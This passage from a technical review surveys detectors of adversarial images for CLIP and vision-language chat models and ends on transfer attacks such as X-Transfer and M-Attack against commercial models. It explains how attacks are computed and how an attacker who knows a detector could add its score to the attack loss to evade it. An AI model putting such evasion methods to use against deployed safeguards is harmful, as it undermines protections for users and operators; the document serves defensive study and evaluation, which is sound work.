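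MagNet did not need attacked images for training, but its effectiveness varied between attacks. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it was less effective against EAD, an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes small, even when the attacker knew nothing about MagNet.

Meng and Chen found that an attacker who knew MagNet's autoencoder could reduce accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10. They ran this test without the detectors, so it measures only the repair step. When MagNet picked one of eight autoencoders at random and the attacker had prepared for just one, accuracy was about 81%. An attacker could prepare for all eight, just as the later attack on randomized squeezers prepared for three cutoffs.

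### Stability under random noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise as the change and looked at the direction in which the answer moved. Let y be the class the model predicts, z any other class and f the logits. The detector measures how much noise η helps z against y, averaged over many random draws:

g_z(x) = average over η of [ f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η) ] − [ f_z(x) − f_y(x) ]

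Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The detector therefore takes g_z, subtracts its average over clean images of class y, and divides by its standard deviation over those same images. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any z.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacked photograph of a cat has logits of 9 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", and that with noise added the logits average 7.5 and 6.9. "Cat" was 3 behind and is now 0.6 behind, so g is 2.4. If g has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for clean dog images, the standardized score is a very unusual 4.2, even though the model still answers "dog". Roth and colleagues found that noise typically moved attacked images toward their original class, but not far enough to restore the label.

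Roth and colleagues concluded that attacked images sit in narrow cones of the wrong class, surrounded by the original class, so a random step tends to lead back toward the original class. Closeness to a class boundary did not explain this for their PGD attack, because attacked images were farther from the nearest boundary on average (0.37) than clean ones (0.27).

The main tests used PGD with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the test caught 93.8% to 99.1% of attacked images, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it caught at least 99.6%, with false-positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. It did far better against PGD than feature squeezing did. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, the test caught 91.6% of attacked images, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

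Roth and colleagues also weakened the perturbations by setting randomly chosen entries to zero. As they zeroed more entries, the test detected fewer attacked images, but fewer attacked images fooled the classifier.

PGD perturbations can be computed to work on average over 100 noisy copies of each image, so that noise will not undo them. The test still caught 71% to 81% of these, with false-positive rates of 2.8% to 4.5%. But *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a way around the test, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attributes the test's weakness to the mistaken belief that oddities of standard attacks appear in all attacks.

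### Test-Time Padding

Feature squeezing and the noise test compare scores for a fixed list of classes, which a bare encoder doesn't have. It is simple to compare embeddings instead. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP*, do this for CLIP by adding a border, 32 pixels wide in their main tests, to the image:

s(x) = cos( φ(x), φ(pad(x)) )

Here φ is CLIP's image encoder. Test-Time Padding (TTP) flags the image if s is 0.8 or lower. It requires only one extra run of the encoder, with no captions, training or access to the encoder's inner layers.

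Li and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism by which the encoder weights different parts of the image. In their examples, the attack draws attention away from the object and the border helps bring it back. Widening the border lowered the similarity for attacked images and hardly affected clean ones, until very wide borders disturbed both and narrowed the gap.

The tests covered three sizes of CLIP and eight datasets, including images of pets, cars, textures and satellite views. PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy to 0.0%. For the ViT-B/32 version, the table gives the share of all images that TTP correctly identified as clean or attacked.

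| Border | Average over eight datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| White | 98.7% | 96.2% |
| Random | 95.8% | 90.7% |

These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms. If half the images were clean, an average accuracy of 98.5% would allow a false-positive rate of up to 3%. Running TTP lowered CLIP's average accuracy on clean images only from 57.4% to 57.1%, which suggests that the real rate was low. But this evidence is indirect, because TTP tries to repair flagged images and may still classify a wrongly flagged one correctly. On attacked images, the repair raised accuracy from 0.0% to 39.7%.

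TTP did much better than TTC, an earlier detector that adds slight noise and measures how far CLIP's embedding moves. TTC relies on the opposite pattern, treating unusually little movement as a sign of attack. Both patterns can occur. PGD may push an embedding so far that slight noise barely moves it, while a border shifts or rescales the whole picture and disrupts the perturbation more thoroughly. Whether an attack is brittle therefore depends on both the attack and the change made to the image.

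The near-perfect detection figures come from PGD at a single budget. Li and colleagues also ran FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but for those they report accuracy after the repair, which doesn't show how many attacks TTP flagged. They also didn't report a test against an attacker who knows about the border. Such an attacker could add a term to the PGD loss that keeps φ(x) and φ(pad(x)) close. Padding and encoding are both differentiable, so PGD could follow the gradient of that term.

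### MirrorCheck

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, make a much larger change and discard the original pixels altogether. Their detector works in three steps:

1. The model under attack writes a caption for the image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the caption.
3. One or more separate image encoders embed both pictures, and the detector flags the image if their average cosine similarity is too low.

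If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a fire truck, the new picture shows a fire truck, and its embedding differs from the original's. The comparison works only if the encoders in the third step still encode the original correctly, so an attack that also fools them could defeat it. To make such an attack harder, one version of MirrorCheck picks the encoders and the text-to-image model at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

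Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table compares the random version of MirrorCheck with feature squeezing, MagNet and JailGuard. JailGuard alters the input in several ways and checks whether the model's responses diverge. AttackVLM is designed to make the model produce a caption the attacker chose, either by transferring an attack from another model or by using queries. Attack-MMFM is designed only to make the answer wrong.

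| Model and attack | Feature squeezing | MagNet | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM by transfer | 61% | 73% | 82% | 94% |
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM by queries | 61% | 85% | 80% | 99% |
| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | – | – | 85% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, Attack-MMFM | – | – | 87% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM by transfer | 54% | 51% | 85% | 67% |

Feature squeezing did not exceed 65% on any model in these tests. Fares and colleagues had to adapt feature squeezing and MagNet to models that write captions, and other adaptations might do better. Still, there is little reason to use either method in its original form to protect a current chat model.

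Fares and colleagues describe MirrorCheck as consistently better than the alternatives, which isn't true for OpenFlamingo or MiniGPT-4. The drop in similarity that it relies on is smaller on MiniGPT-4. With five encoders and the least noise, the average similarity there was 0.61 for clean images and 0.52 for attacked ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.44 on BLIP-2. Even a correct caption leaves out most of what a picture contains, so the image generated from it is never a close match for the original, which limits how much further an attack can lower the similarity.

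The accuracy figures also depend on the threshold. Fares and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Finding it requires attacked images, and it can allow many false alarms.

The MirrorCheck paper tested an attacker who knew the entire system. The main obstacle is that gradients cannot pass through a caption, because it consists of separate words. The attack therefore used a small network, trained to translate the captioning model's internal features into the text-to-image model's input, to approximate the gradient. It also averaged over the detector's random choices. When the attack had a budget of 8/255 and ran for 100 steps, MirrorCheck's accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders.

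This result is weaker than it looks, because the test used only 10 pairs of images and targets. A detector that catches all of 10 independent attacks could plausibly still miss as many as 26% of such attacks. On the same captioning model, MirrorCheck with seven encoders was only about 91% accurate against the transfer version of AttackVLM, which ignores the detector. The attack in the 10-pair test was probably poorly optimized, as in some of GeoDetect's adaptive tests.

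MirrorCheck is also slow. It took about 15 seconds per image, including 5 seconds to generate the new picture. Fares and colleagues reduced the total to 1.2 seconds by using 10 generation steps instead of 50, and they describe the resulting loss in performance as small.

### Detectors based on diffusion models

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A detector can also use a diffusion model to clean the incoming image directly, without captioning it first. It then uses the cleaned image in the same way that MagNet uses its reconstruction.

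Fares and colleagues included two such methods in their comparison. DiffPure, originally a way to clean attacked images before classification, was 62% to 83% accurate as a detector. CIDER, which measures how well the image matches the accompanying text before and after denoising, was 77% to 87% accurate. It was less accurate than MirrorCheck on BLIP-2 but much more accurate on MiniGPT-4, where it reached 85%.

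A detector that uses a diffusion model can still be easy to attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested detectors that recognize AI-generated images by how well a diffusion model can reconstruct them. The study trained three kinds of detector on images from each of four generators, then attacked all twelve with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The detectors were reliable on unaltered images, but their accuracy under attack was close to 0%. Diffusion-based detectors of adversarial images could also have this weakness, since an attacker who can compute or approximate the gradient of the reconstruction can use it to steer the detector's score.

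### False alarms on clean images

A detector that compares answers can also flag clean images, because attacks are only one reason an answer changes. A model may have low confidence in its label for a clean image that is dark, shows two objects or belongs to a category that the model classifies poorly. Squeezing such an image can change the label. Median smoothing with a 2-by-2 window lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier on clean images from 69.7% to 65.4%, so it must have changed the answer on at least 4% of them.

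This may explain why feature squeezing had a false-positive rate of 8.3% on ImageNet, although its threshold was set for 5%. The excess false positives occurred on photographs from the same collection.

MirrorCheck can also raise a false alarm when the model misdescribes an unusual clean image, or when the text-to-image model cannot draw what the caption describes. In either case, the generated picture will differ from the original, just as it does after an attack. An operator may still find a flag on a wrong caption useful, but cannot treat it as evidence of an attacker.

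TTP has the best evidence on unusual images, because the same threshold of 0.8 worked on datasets as different as pets and satellite photographs. But these are standard test images, and Xu and colleagues, Meng and Chen, and Li and colleagues all measured performance on clean images of this kind, not on heavily compressed or grainy uploads.

The effect of grainy or heavily compressed uploads probably depends on the detector. Smoothing changes a grainy photograph more than a clean one, so grain could raise the feature-squeezing score. Strong compression has already removed much of the fine detail that smoothing would remove, which could lower the score, but it can also lower the model's confidence in its answer. An operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on real uploads to find out.

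## Tests on fixed attacks: detectors that use captions or an implanted probe

CLIP can compare an image with any sentence, including one that describes the image's condition. Two detectors from 2026 use this to look for signs of an attack in the image's similarities to a fixed list of captions. A third, also from 2026, edits the encoder so that one layer responds strongly to attacked images.

### A4D: ten captions about damage

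Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, compared each image with ten captions, including "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". Their detector, A4D, runs its own copy of CLIP alongside the classifier it protects, so it needs no access to that classifier.

A4D first computes the cosine similarity uⱼ between the image and each caption j. Some captions are closer to all images than others, so it standardizes the similarities using 200 clean images:

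ũⱼ = (uⱼ − mⱼ) / dⱼ

Here mⱼ is the average similarity of the clean images to caption j, and dⱼ is the standard deviation. The score is a weighted sum:

score(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ũⱼ

The weights vⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make this sum vary most among the 200 clean images, given that their squares add up to 1. For two captions whose similarities rise and fall together, both weights are 0.71. Suppose the clean averages are 0.20 and 0.18, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. An image with similarities of 0.23 and 0.22 is 3 and 2 standard deviations above average, so its score is 0.71 × (3 + 2) ≈ 3.5, compared with an average of zero for clean images.

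These weights describe how clean images differ from one another, so the score detects attacks only if attacks change images in similar ways. This overlap may exist because clean photographs vary in graininess and attacks make CLIP encode an image as if it were grainier. If so, naturally grainy photographs would also score high.

The tests used four classifiers and small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, Square and the iterated FGSM had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC.

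| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| AutoAttack | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Square | 93.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.0% | 86.3% | 77.3% | 62.8% |
| DeepFool | 77.6% | 85.6% | 78.6% | 63.5% |

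To explain the weak results on the last two attacks, Krakover and colleagues extracted the edges from 200 images and from their perturbations, and measured how closely the two sets of edges matched. Perturbations from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool followed the image's edges more closely than those from the other attacks, so they looked less like the added noise that CLIP is sensitive to.

But these two attacks also search for the smallest change that works, while the others may use a full budget of 8/255. The comparison did not control for perturbation size, so the weak results could be due to size, shape or both. Testing attacks of equal size that differ only in how closely they follow edges would isolate the effect of shape.

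A much simpler tool, which uses a wavelet transform to estimate noise from an image's finest details, did nearly as well on some of the noisier attacks. For Wide-ResNet, its AUROC was 99.6% on FGSM and 97.4% on PGD. It was at chance for every classifier on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and reached only 57% to 70% on Square. The captions therefore help most on attacks that are hard to detect by measuring noise, though A4D is also least reliable on those attacks.

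Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot, meaning that it needs no attacked images to learn from. They trained no weights on attacked images, but they did use such images to design the method. They chose the captions by hand according to how well each one separated clean from attacked images on a validation set. They included "An image with noise", although "A noisy image" separated them poorly. They also used attacked images to compare four ways of combining the similarities, and kept the best. The validation results for DeiT-Small equal the main results to two decimal places on all seven attacks, so they may have chosen and tested the method on the same images. The choice of combination mattered little, since using the largest similarity instead would have lowered the average AUROC only from 92.5% to 91.5%. The choice of captions could matter much more, given how differently the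 two near-synonyms performed.

Krakover and colleagues believe they are the first to try using CLIP for this task. Li and colleagues had already used CLIP's embeddings to detect attacks on CLIP, so what is new in A4D is using CLIP to detect attacks on other models. This focus on other models limits what the results show about vision encoders. An attack on CLIP optimizes the same embedding that A4D uses to compute its score, and no test shows whether such an attack moves the embedding toward or away from the captions about damage.

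The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about A4D. Such an attacker could download CLIP, guess or obtain the captions, and add the score to the PGD loss as a penalty.

### Response profiles: 43 measurements from 70 ordinary captions

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used 70 captions about ordinary subjects instead of damage, in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that makes CLIP label a ship as a frog changes the image's similarity to captions about ships and frogs. It may also leave the similarities to the other captions in a combination that is rare among clean images.

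The detector condenses the 70 similarities, together with a few measurements of the embedding, into 43 numbers:

| Group | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 28 | The sum of positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the maximum in each category |
| Concentration | 2 | How evenly the similarity is spread over the categories, and the gap between the top two |
| Caption graph | 5 | Whether captions with related meanings have similar scores |
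| Graph smoothing | 3 | How the similarities change when each is averaged with those of related captions |
| Distance from clean images | 2 | The Mahalanobis distance from clean similarities in the two strongest categories |
| Stability | 2 | How far the embedding and the similarities move when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast |
| Embedding length | 1 | The length of the image embedding |

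The last number carries no information as defined, because the formula uses an embedding already scaled to a length of 1.

To build the caption graph, Vashagh and Razavi-Far linked each caption to the captions with the most similar text embeddings. The main measurement on it is the energy:

E(x) = Σ over linked pairs (i, j) of Aᵢⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where sᵢ is the image's similarity to caption i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Suppose a caption about boats and one about ships have a link of strength 1. If a clean image has similarities of 0.27 and 0.26, the pair adds 0.0001 to the energy. If an attack lowers the second to 0.19, the pair adds 0.0064, which is 64 times as much.

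A small neural network, trained like Metzen's detector on clean images and attacked copies, turns the 43 numbers into a score. In a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the category and concentration measurements alone caught 74.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the graph measurements raised this to 84.0%, adding the stability measurements instead raised it to 88.3%, and using all 43 raised it to 92.9%. The stability measurements, which gave the larger gain, compare the image with altered copies, as feature squeezing and TTP do.

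The main tests used attacks on three versions of CLIP, with images from CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. PGD could change each pixel by about 8 or 10 brightness levels out of 255, depending on the dataset. MI-FGSM is an iterated attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, and Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of its pixels. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

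| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on PGD | Lowest result when trained only on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.9% | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

AutoAttack and MI-FGSM are closely related to PGD, so Carlini-Wagner and Flow are harder tests of generalization. The detector still separated those two attacks from clean images fairly well, whereas Metzen's network often did poorly on attacks it was not trained on.

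The profile's advantage over CLIP's confidence in its top label, a simpler score that needs no training, varies with the data. On Tiny-ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16, the confidence score did slightly better than the profile on four of the five attacks. On STL-10, the confidence score's AUROC ranged from 58% to 91%, while the profile's stayed above 95% when it was trained and tested on the same attack.

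### When the attack takes the response profile into account

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked their detector and four embedding-distance scores, generating separate attacks for each with knowledge of that detector. They used the same encoder (a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP) and the same data throughout. The table gives the average AUROC over the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
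|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| Kernel density | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |

The response profile did best, but it also lost much of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it had detected each of these three attacks with at least 98.9% accuracy when the attacker did not try to evade it.

The paper does not give the objective these attacks optimized or the share of attacked images that still fooled CLIP, and both affect the comparison. If an attack lowers the detection score but no longer changes the label, the detector loses AUROC even though the attack has failed. The response profile is also harder to optimize against than an average distance, because it involves four views of the image and switches between categories as their ranking changes. Its lead of 9 to 10 points over the best distance score could therefore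 come partly from a weaker attack.

The k-NN results agree with GeoDetect's own adaptive tests. LID held up better than k-NN in most of those tests but did worst here, so its ranking depends on the attack and the data.

Running the encoder four times also slows the full detector, which needed about 29 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 for k-NN. A version without the altered copies took 13 milliseconds but lacked the most useful group of measurements.

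### Backdoor as Probe: editing a layer to respond to attacks

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network that makes it respond in a way chosen by whoever planted the rule when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Backdoors are usually attacks, but in *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted one in CLIP as a defense, using the typical effect of an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. An earlier defense used a separate planted honeypot for each class, which doesn't suit CLIP because CLIP has no fixed list of classes.

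They edited one matrix of weights, W, in the sixth layer of the image encoder. It multiplies a vector h, which is part of the encoder's running summary of the image. To find out how attacks change h, they attacked N = 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD and averaged the shift:

Δ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ h(xᵢ attacked) − h(xᵢ clean) ]

Clean images also vary along this average direction, so it would make a poor trigger by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the 256 directions vⱼ in which clean images are least active, and gave each one the weight

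aⱼ = (vⱼ · Δ) / σⱼ²

where σⱼ² measures the activity of clean images in that direction. Suppose attacks shift h by 0.3 in a direction where σⱼ² is 1, and by 0.1 in a direction where it is 0.01. The weights are 0.3 and 10, so the second direction dominates although the shift there is smaller. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same principle. The trigger t is the weighted sum of these directions, scaled to a length of 5.

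Next they chose the response, y, a direction in the layer's output. They started from the embedding of "a white teapot", kept only the part that lies in 32 directions where clean outputs are least active, and scaled it to a length of 40. The edit ΔW has to turn t into y while changing the weights as little as possible:

minimize ‖ΔW‖² subject to ΔW · t = y

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ, the minimum satisfies ΔW = λtᵀ. Putting this into the constraint gives λ‖t‖² = y, and therefore

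ΔW = y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

The layer now uses W + ΔW. No training is involved beyond collecting the clean and attacked activations. The detector reads the layer's output along y. Writing ŷ and t̂ for y and t scaled to a length of 1, the score is:

p(x) = ŷᵀ W h + (‖y‖ / ‖t‖) · t̂ᵀ h = ŷᵀ W h + 8 · t̂ᵀ h

The first term is the layer's response before the edit, which is small for clean images because of how y was chosen. The second is 8 times the component of h along the trigger.

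This formula also shows that detection does not require the backdoor. The edit acts after h, so a defender could compute t̂ᵀh in the original model and set a threshold on it. Like NEARSIDE, the detector is in effect a single direction in feature space, but it lies in a middle layer and is weighted toward directions in which clean images hardly vary. The choice of a teapot matters very little, since accuracy after repair on attacked images stayed between 52.1% and 52.3% when Wang and colleagues replaced it with a sports car, a chair or a cat.

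### The threshold, and what the repair results show about detection

Wang and colleagues flag an image if p(x) is at least 1.93. This threshold gave a false-positive rate of 5% on clean ImageNet images set aside for calibration. They used it for 16 datasets, from pets and cars to satellite images and tissue slides. They present the detection results as ROC curves and describe the areas under them as consistently high, but their main tables give accuracy after repair.

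The repair changes a flagged image by up to 4/255 in three steps. Two steps move the image's embedding away from where the attack put it, and one moves its features back toward those of clean images. The main test used PGD with 10 steps and a budget of only 1/255. Repair raised average accuracy under this attack from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered it on clean images from 63.6% to 61.1%. The table shows the results for an attack budget of 4/255.

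| Type of dataset | Original CLIP, clean images | After repair, PGD at 1/255 | After repair, PGD at 4/255 | After repair, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 79.4% | 62.9% | 57.2% | 35.3% |
| Pets, flowers, food and cars | 76.2% | 61.0% | 43.1% | 17.4% |
| Scenes | 40.3% | 32.0% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Specialized images | 39.2% | 38.0% | 29.1% | 13.8% |

As with TTP, accuracy after repair is only indirect evidence about detection, because much of the result comes from the repair, even at 1/255. With the same probe and threshold, removing the two steps that move the embedding away lowered accuracy on attacked images from 52.3% to 22.3%.

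The results on clean images confirm that false alarms occur. Adding those two steps lowered accuracy on these images from 62.3% to 61.1%, and the repair can change an image's label only if the probe has flagged it. Accuracy fell most on photographs of cars, from 65.2% to 58.8%. Some of that loss could come from the edit itself, which slightly changes every image's embedding.

The paper's timings seem to leave out these false alarms. Clean images took 3.75 milliseconds on average, including 3.56 for detection, while a repair took about 54. The average could be that low only if fewer than 1% of clean images were repaired. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would be about 6.3 milliseconds.

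The repair helped very little for chat models. Wang and colleagues tested it on LLaVA with 100 photographs and two attacks with a budget of 16/255. The attacks lowered a caption-quality score from 100 to 21.1 and 19.1, and the repair raised it only to 24.6 and 23.6. A system that refuses flagged images would not need the repair, so its detection rate matters more than these scores.

### An attacker who avoids the probe

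Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the probe. The attack maximizes

L(x) − β · max(0, p(x) − 1.93)

where L is the edited model's classification loss. The penalty applies only while the image is above the threshold, so the attacker spends no effort on lowering the score further than necessary. The tests used ImageNet, 10 steps and a budget of 1/255.

| Penalty weight β | Accuracy without the defense | Accuracy with the defense |
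|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

At β = 0.1, almost every attacked image would be mislabeled without repair, so nearly all of the 27.2% with correct labels must have been flagged and repaired. The attack therefore failed to hide at least about a quarter of the images from the probe. The share flagged was probably higher, because repair often fails on flagged images. If the probe caught all of the ordinary attacks and repair worked equally well on both kinds of attack, the probe still flagged about 69% of the images.

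This was a weak test because ten steps give an attacker little room to satisfy two goals at once, and the best of three penalty weights is unlikely to be the best possible one. The attack also wasn't designed to survive the repair, so an image that stayed above the threshold had no protection against it. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* found that six recent defenses for CLIP failed under basic adaptive attacks, and attributes the failures to their reliance on a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images. The probe relies on this kind of measurement too.

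### PIP: an earlier detector for chat models

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, looked for signs of an attack in the language model that receives the encoder's output. They asked a chat model an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?", and recorded the model's attention to each part of its image input as it produced the first word. They ignored the answer itself. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the attention patterns for 5,000 clean images from those for 5,000 copies attacked with PGD at 8/255.

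On InstructBLIP, a model built around such an encoder, PIP caught 96.5% of attacks on the language model's output, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. It caught all of the attacks on the image encoder, but with a false-positive rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the new type of attack, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because false positives come from clean images, which the attack does not alter. The two tests must have differed in the clean images, the classifier or the threshold. Requiring an alarm on at least two of three irrelevant questions reduced the 10% rate to about 1%.

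PIP's detection rate fell for smaller perturbations, to 82.8% at 4/255 and 38.2% at 2/255. A perturbation of 2/255 is still large enough to do serious harm to a chat model. The paper reports no attack designed to keep the attention pattern normal.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access to the protected model | Attacked images | Clean images | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
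| A4D | None | To choose the captions and the way of combining them | 200 | One run of a separate CLIP |
| Response profile | The encoder's embeddings | To train the detector | A training set | Four runs of the encoder |
| Backdoor as Probe | Weights and internal features | 1,000, to find the trigger | 1,000, plus some to set the threshold | One run of the encoder, plus any repair |
| PIP | Attention inside the chat model | 5,000, to train the classifier | 5,000 | One extra run of the chat model |

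Needing access to the model is rarely a problem for the company that runs it, but it is for someone who puts a filter in front of another company's service. Of these four detectors, only A4D fits that case. A4D can also be kept when the company replaces its model, although its performance may drop, as the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny show. The other three need new calibration or training for each new encoder or chat model, because directions in feature space and patterns of attention differ between models.

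All of these designs, including A4D's, used attacked images at some point, so an operator who adopts one also adopts its developers' choice of attacks. That choice is easiest to change in Backdoor as Probe, where adding a new attack means averaging another set of shifts and solving the same equation again. But one direction may not work well for several attacks. If two attacks shift the features in opposite directions, their shifts cancel in the average, and the operator would need a separate probe for each attack, with its own false alarms.

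## Tests on attacks made on a different model or through queries

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks computed on the protected model itself. Someone who attacks a commercial chat model usually can't do this, because the company keeps the weights secret. They have to either compute the attack on a public surrogate model, which is called a transfer attack, or send queries to the victim, the model they want to fool.

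### Why perturbations transfer between encoders

A perturbation transfers if the surrogate and the victim respond in the same way to the same pixel changes. The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain small perturbations shows how much depends on this. Suppose the attacker shifts all n values of an image by ε, up or down according to the signs of the surrogate's weights. Let a be the share of values for which the victim's weight has the same sign. If the victim's weights all have about the same size m, its sum changes by

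(2a − 1) · ε · m · n

If all the signs agree, this is as effective as an attack on the victim itself, and if half agree, it has no effect. At 55% agreement, the attack has a tenth of its full effect, so a budget of 20/255 has the same effect as 2/255 with full agreement. Encoders aren't linear, but the formula helps explain why attacks made on a single surrogate often fail, as in Silva and colleagues' test, and why transfer attacks tend to need large budgets.

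Attackers can raise the agreement by averaging the gradients of several surrogates. Part of each gradient reflects features that many models share, and the rest is specific to that surrogate. Averaging preserves the shared part and tends to cancel the rest.

### X-Transfer: one perturbation for every image

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation δ that an attacker can add to any image. It minimizes the average, over many images x and surrogate encoders φᵢ, of

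sim( φᵢ(x + δ), φᵢ(x) )

where sim measures the similarity of two embeddings. They assembled up to 64 public CLIP encoders, but using all of them at every step would be slow. Each step therefore uses only the encoders with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √( 2 · ln n / nᵢ )

Here Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's similarity, which is high if the perturbation hasn't yet fooled it. nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used encoder i, and n is the total for all encoders. After 100 selections, an encoder with R = 0.8 and 30 uses scores 1.35, while one with R = 0.5 and 5 uses scores 1.86. The attack picks the second because it has used that encoder so rarely. With 16 encoders, using one per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

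The perturbation had a budget of 12/255. Huang and colleagues tested it on nine CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates and on four chat or captioning models. They defined the success rate as the share of clean performance that the attack removed.

| Surrogates available | Classification, nine CLIP encoders | Captioning, LLaVA | Captioning, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
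| 16 | 69.2% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The classification figures are averages over eight datasets. With 64 surrogates, results ranged from 57.1% on STL-10 to 97.8% on CIFAR-100. LLaVA lost 25% to 40% of its performance across four captioning and question-answering datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA's performance far more with a much smaller perturbation budget, but they had the model's weights and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

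### M-Attack: matching a target image

An attacker may want the victim to describe something specific that isn't in the picture. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), does this by making an image's embedding resemble that of a target image. Each step works as follows:

1. Crop a random part of the attacked image, covering 50% to 100% of it, and enlarge the crop to the original size.
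2. Embed the crop with several surrogates, including three versions of CLIP, and measure the average cosine similarity to the embedding of the target image or a crop of it.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that raises this similarity, and clip the change to the budget.

Without cropping, an attack can fit the surrogates too closely. When Li, Zhao and colleagues matched whole images instead of crops, the attacked image came closest to the target in the surrogates' embedding space, but the attack succeeded least often on chat models. Cropping forces many parts of the image to carry recognizable details of the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that these details transfer because models trained on different data all have to recognize the main objects in a picture.

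Random crops overlap most in the middle of the image, so the perturbation becomes most detailed there, which is often where the main object is. An earlier attack, AdvDiffVLM, puts its changes in visually unimportant areas. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe its success against commercial models as limited, but it differs from the random-crop attack in too many ways to attribute this to location alone.

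M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduced its successor, M-Attack-V2. The paper found that two heavily overlapping crops can produce almost unrelated gradients, so M-Attack-V2 keeps what the gradients from different crops have in common. It also uses more reference images for the target and a more varied set of surrogate models.

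M-Attack-V2 was tested on six commercial models and succeeded least often on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 60% to 61%. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. The test used 100 pairs of images, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, M-Attack-V2 and every other transfer attack in the comparison were weak on these two models. Transfer attacks therefore work on current commercial models, but only with larger perturbations than many white-box attacks need.

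### Which model the detector reads

"Detecting transfer attacks" can mean three different things, depending on the model whose features or answers the detector uses:

- A detector can read the surrogate on which the attacker computed the perturbation.
- It can read the victim, which the attacker wants to fool.
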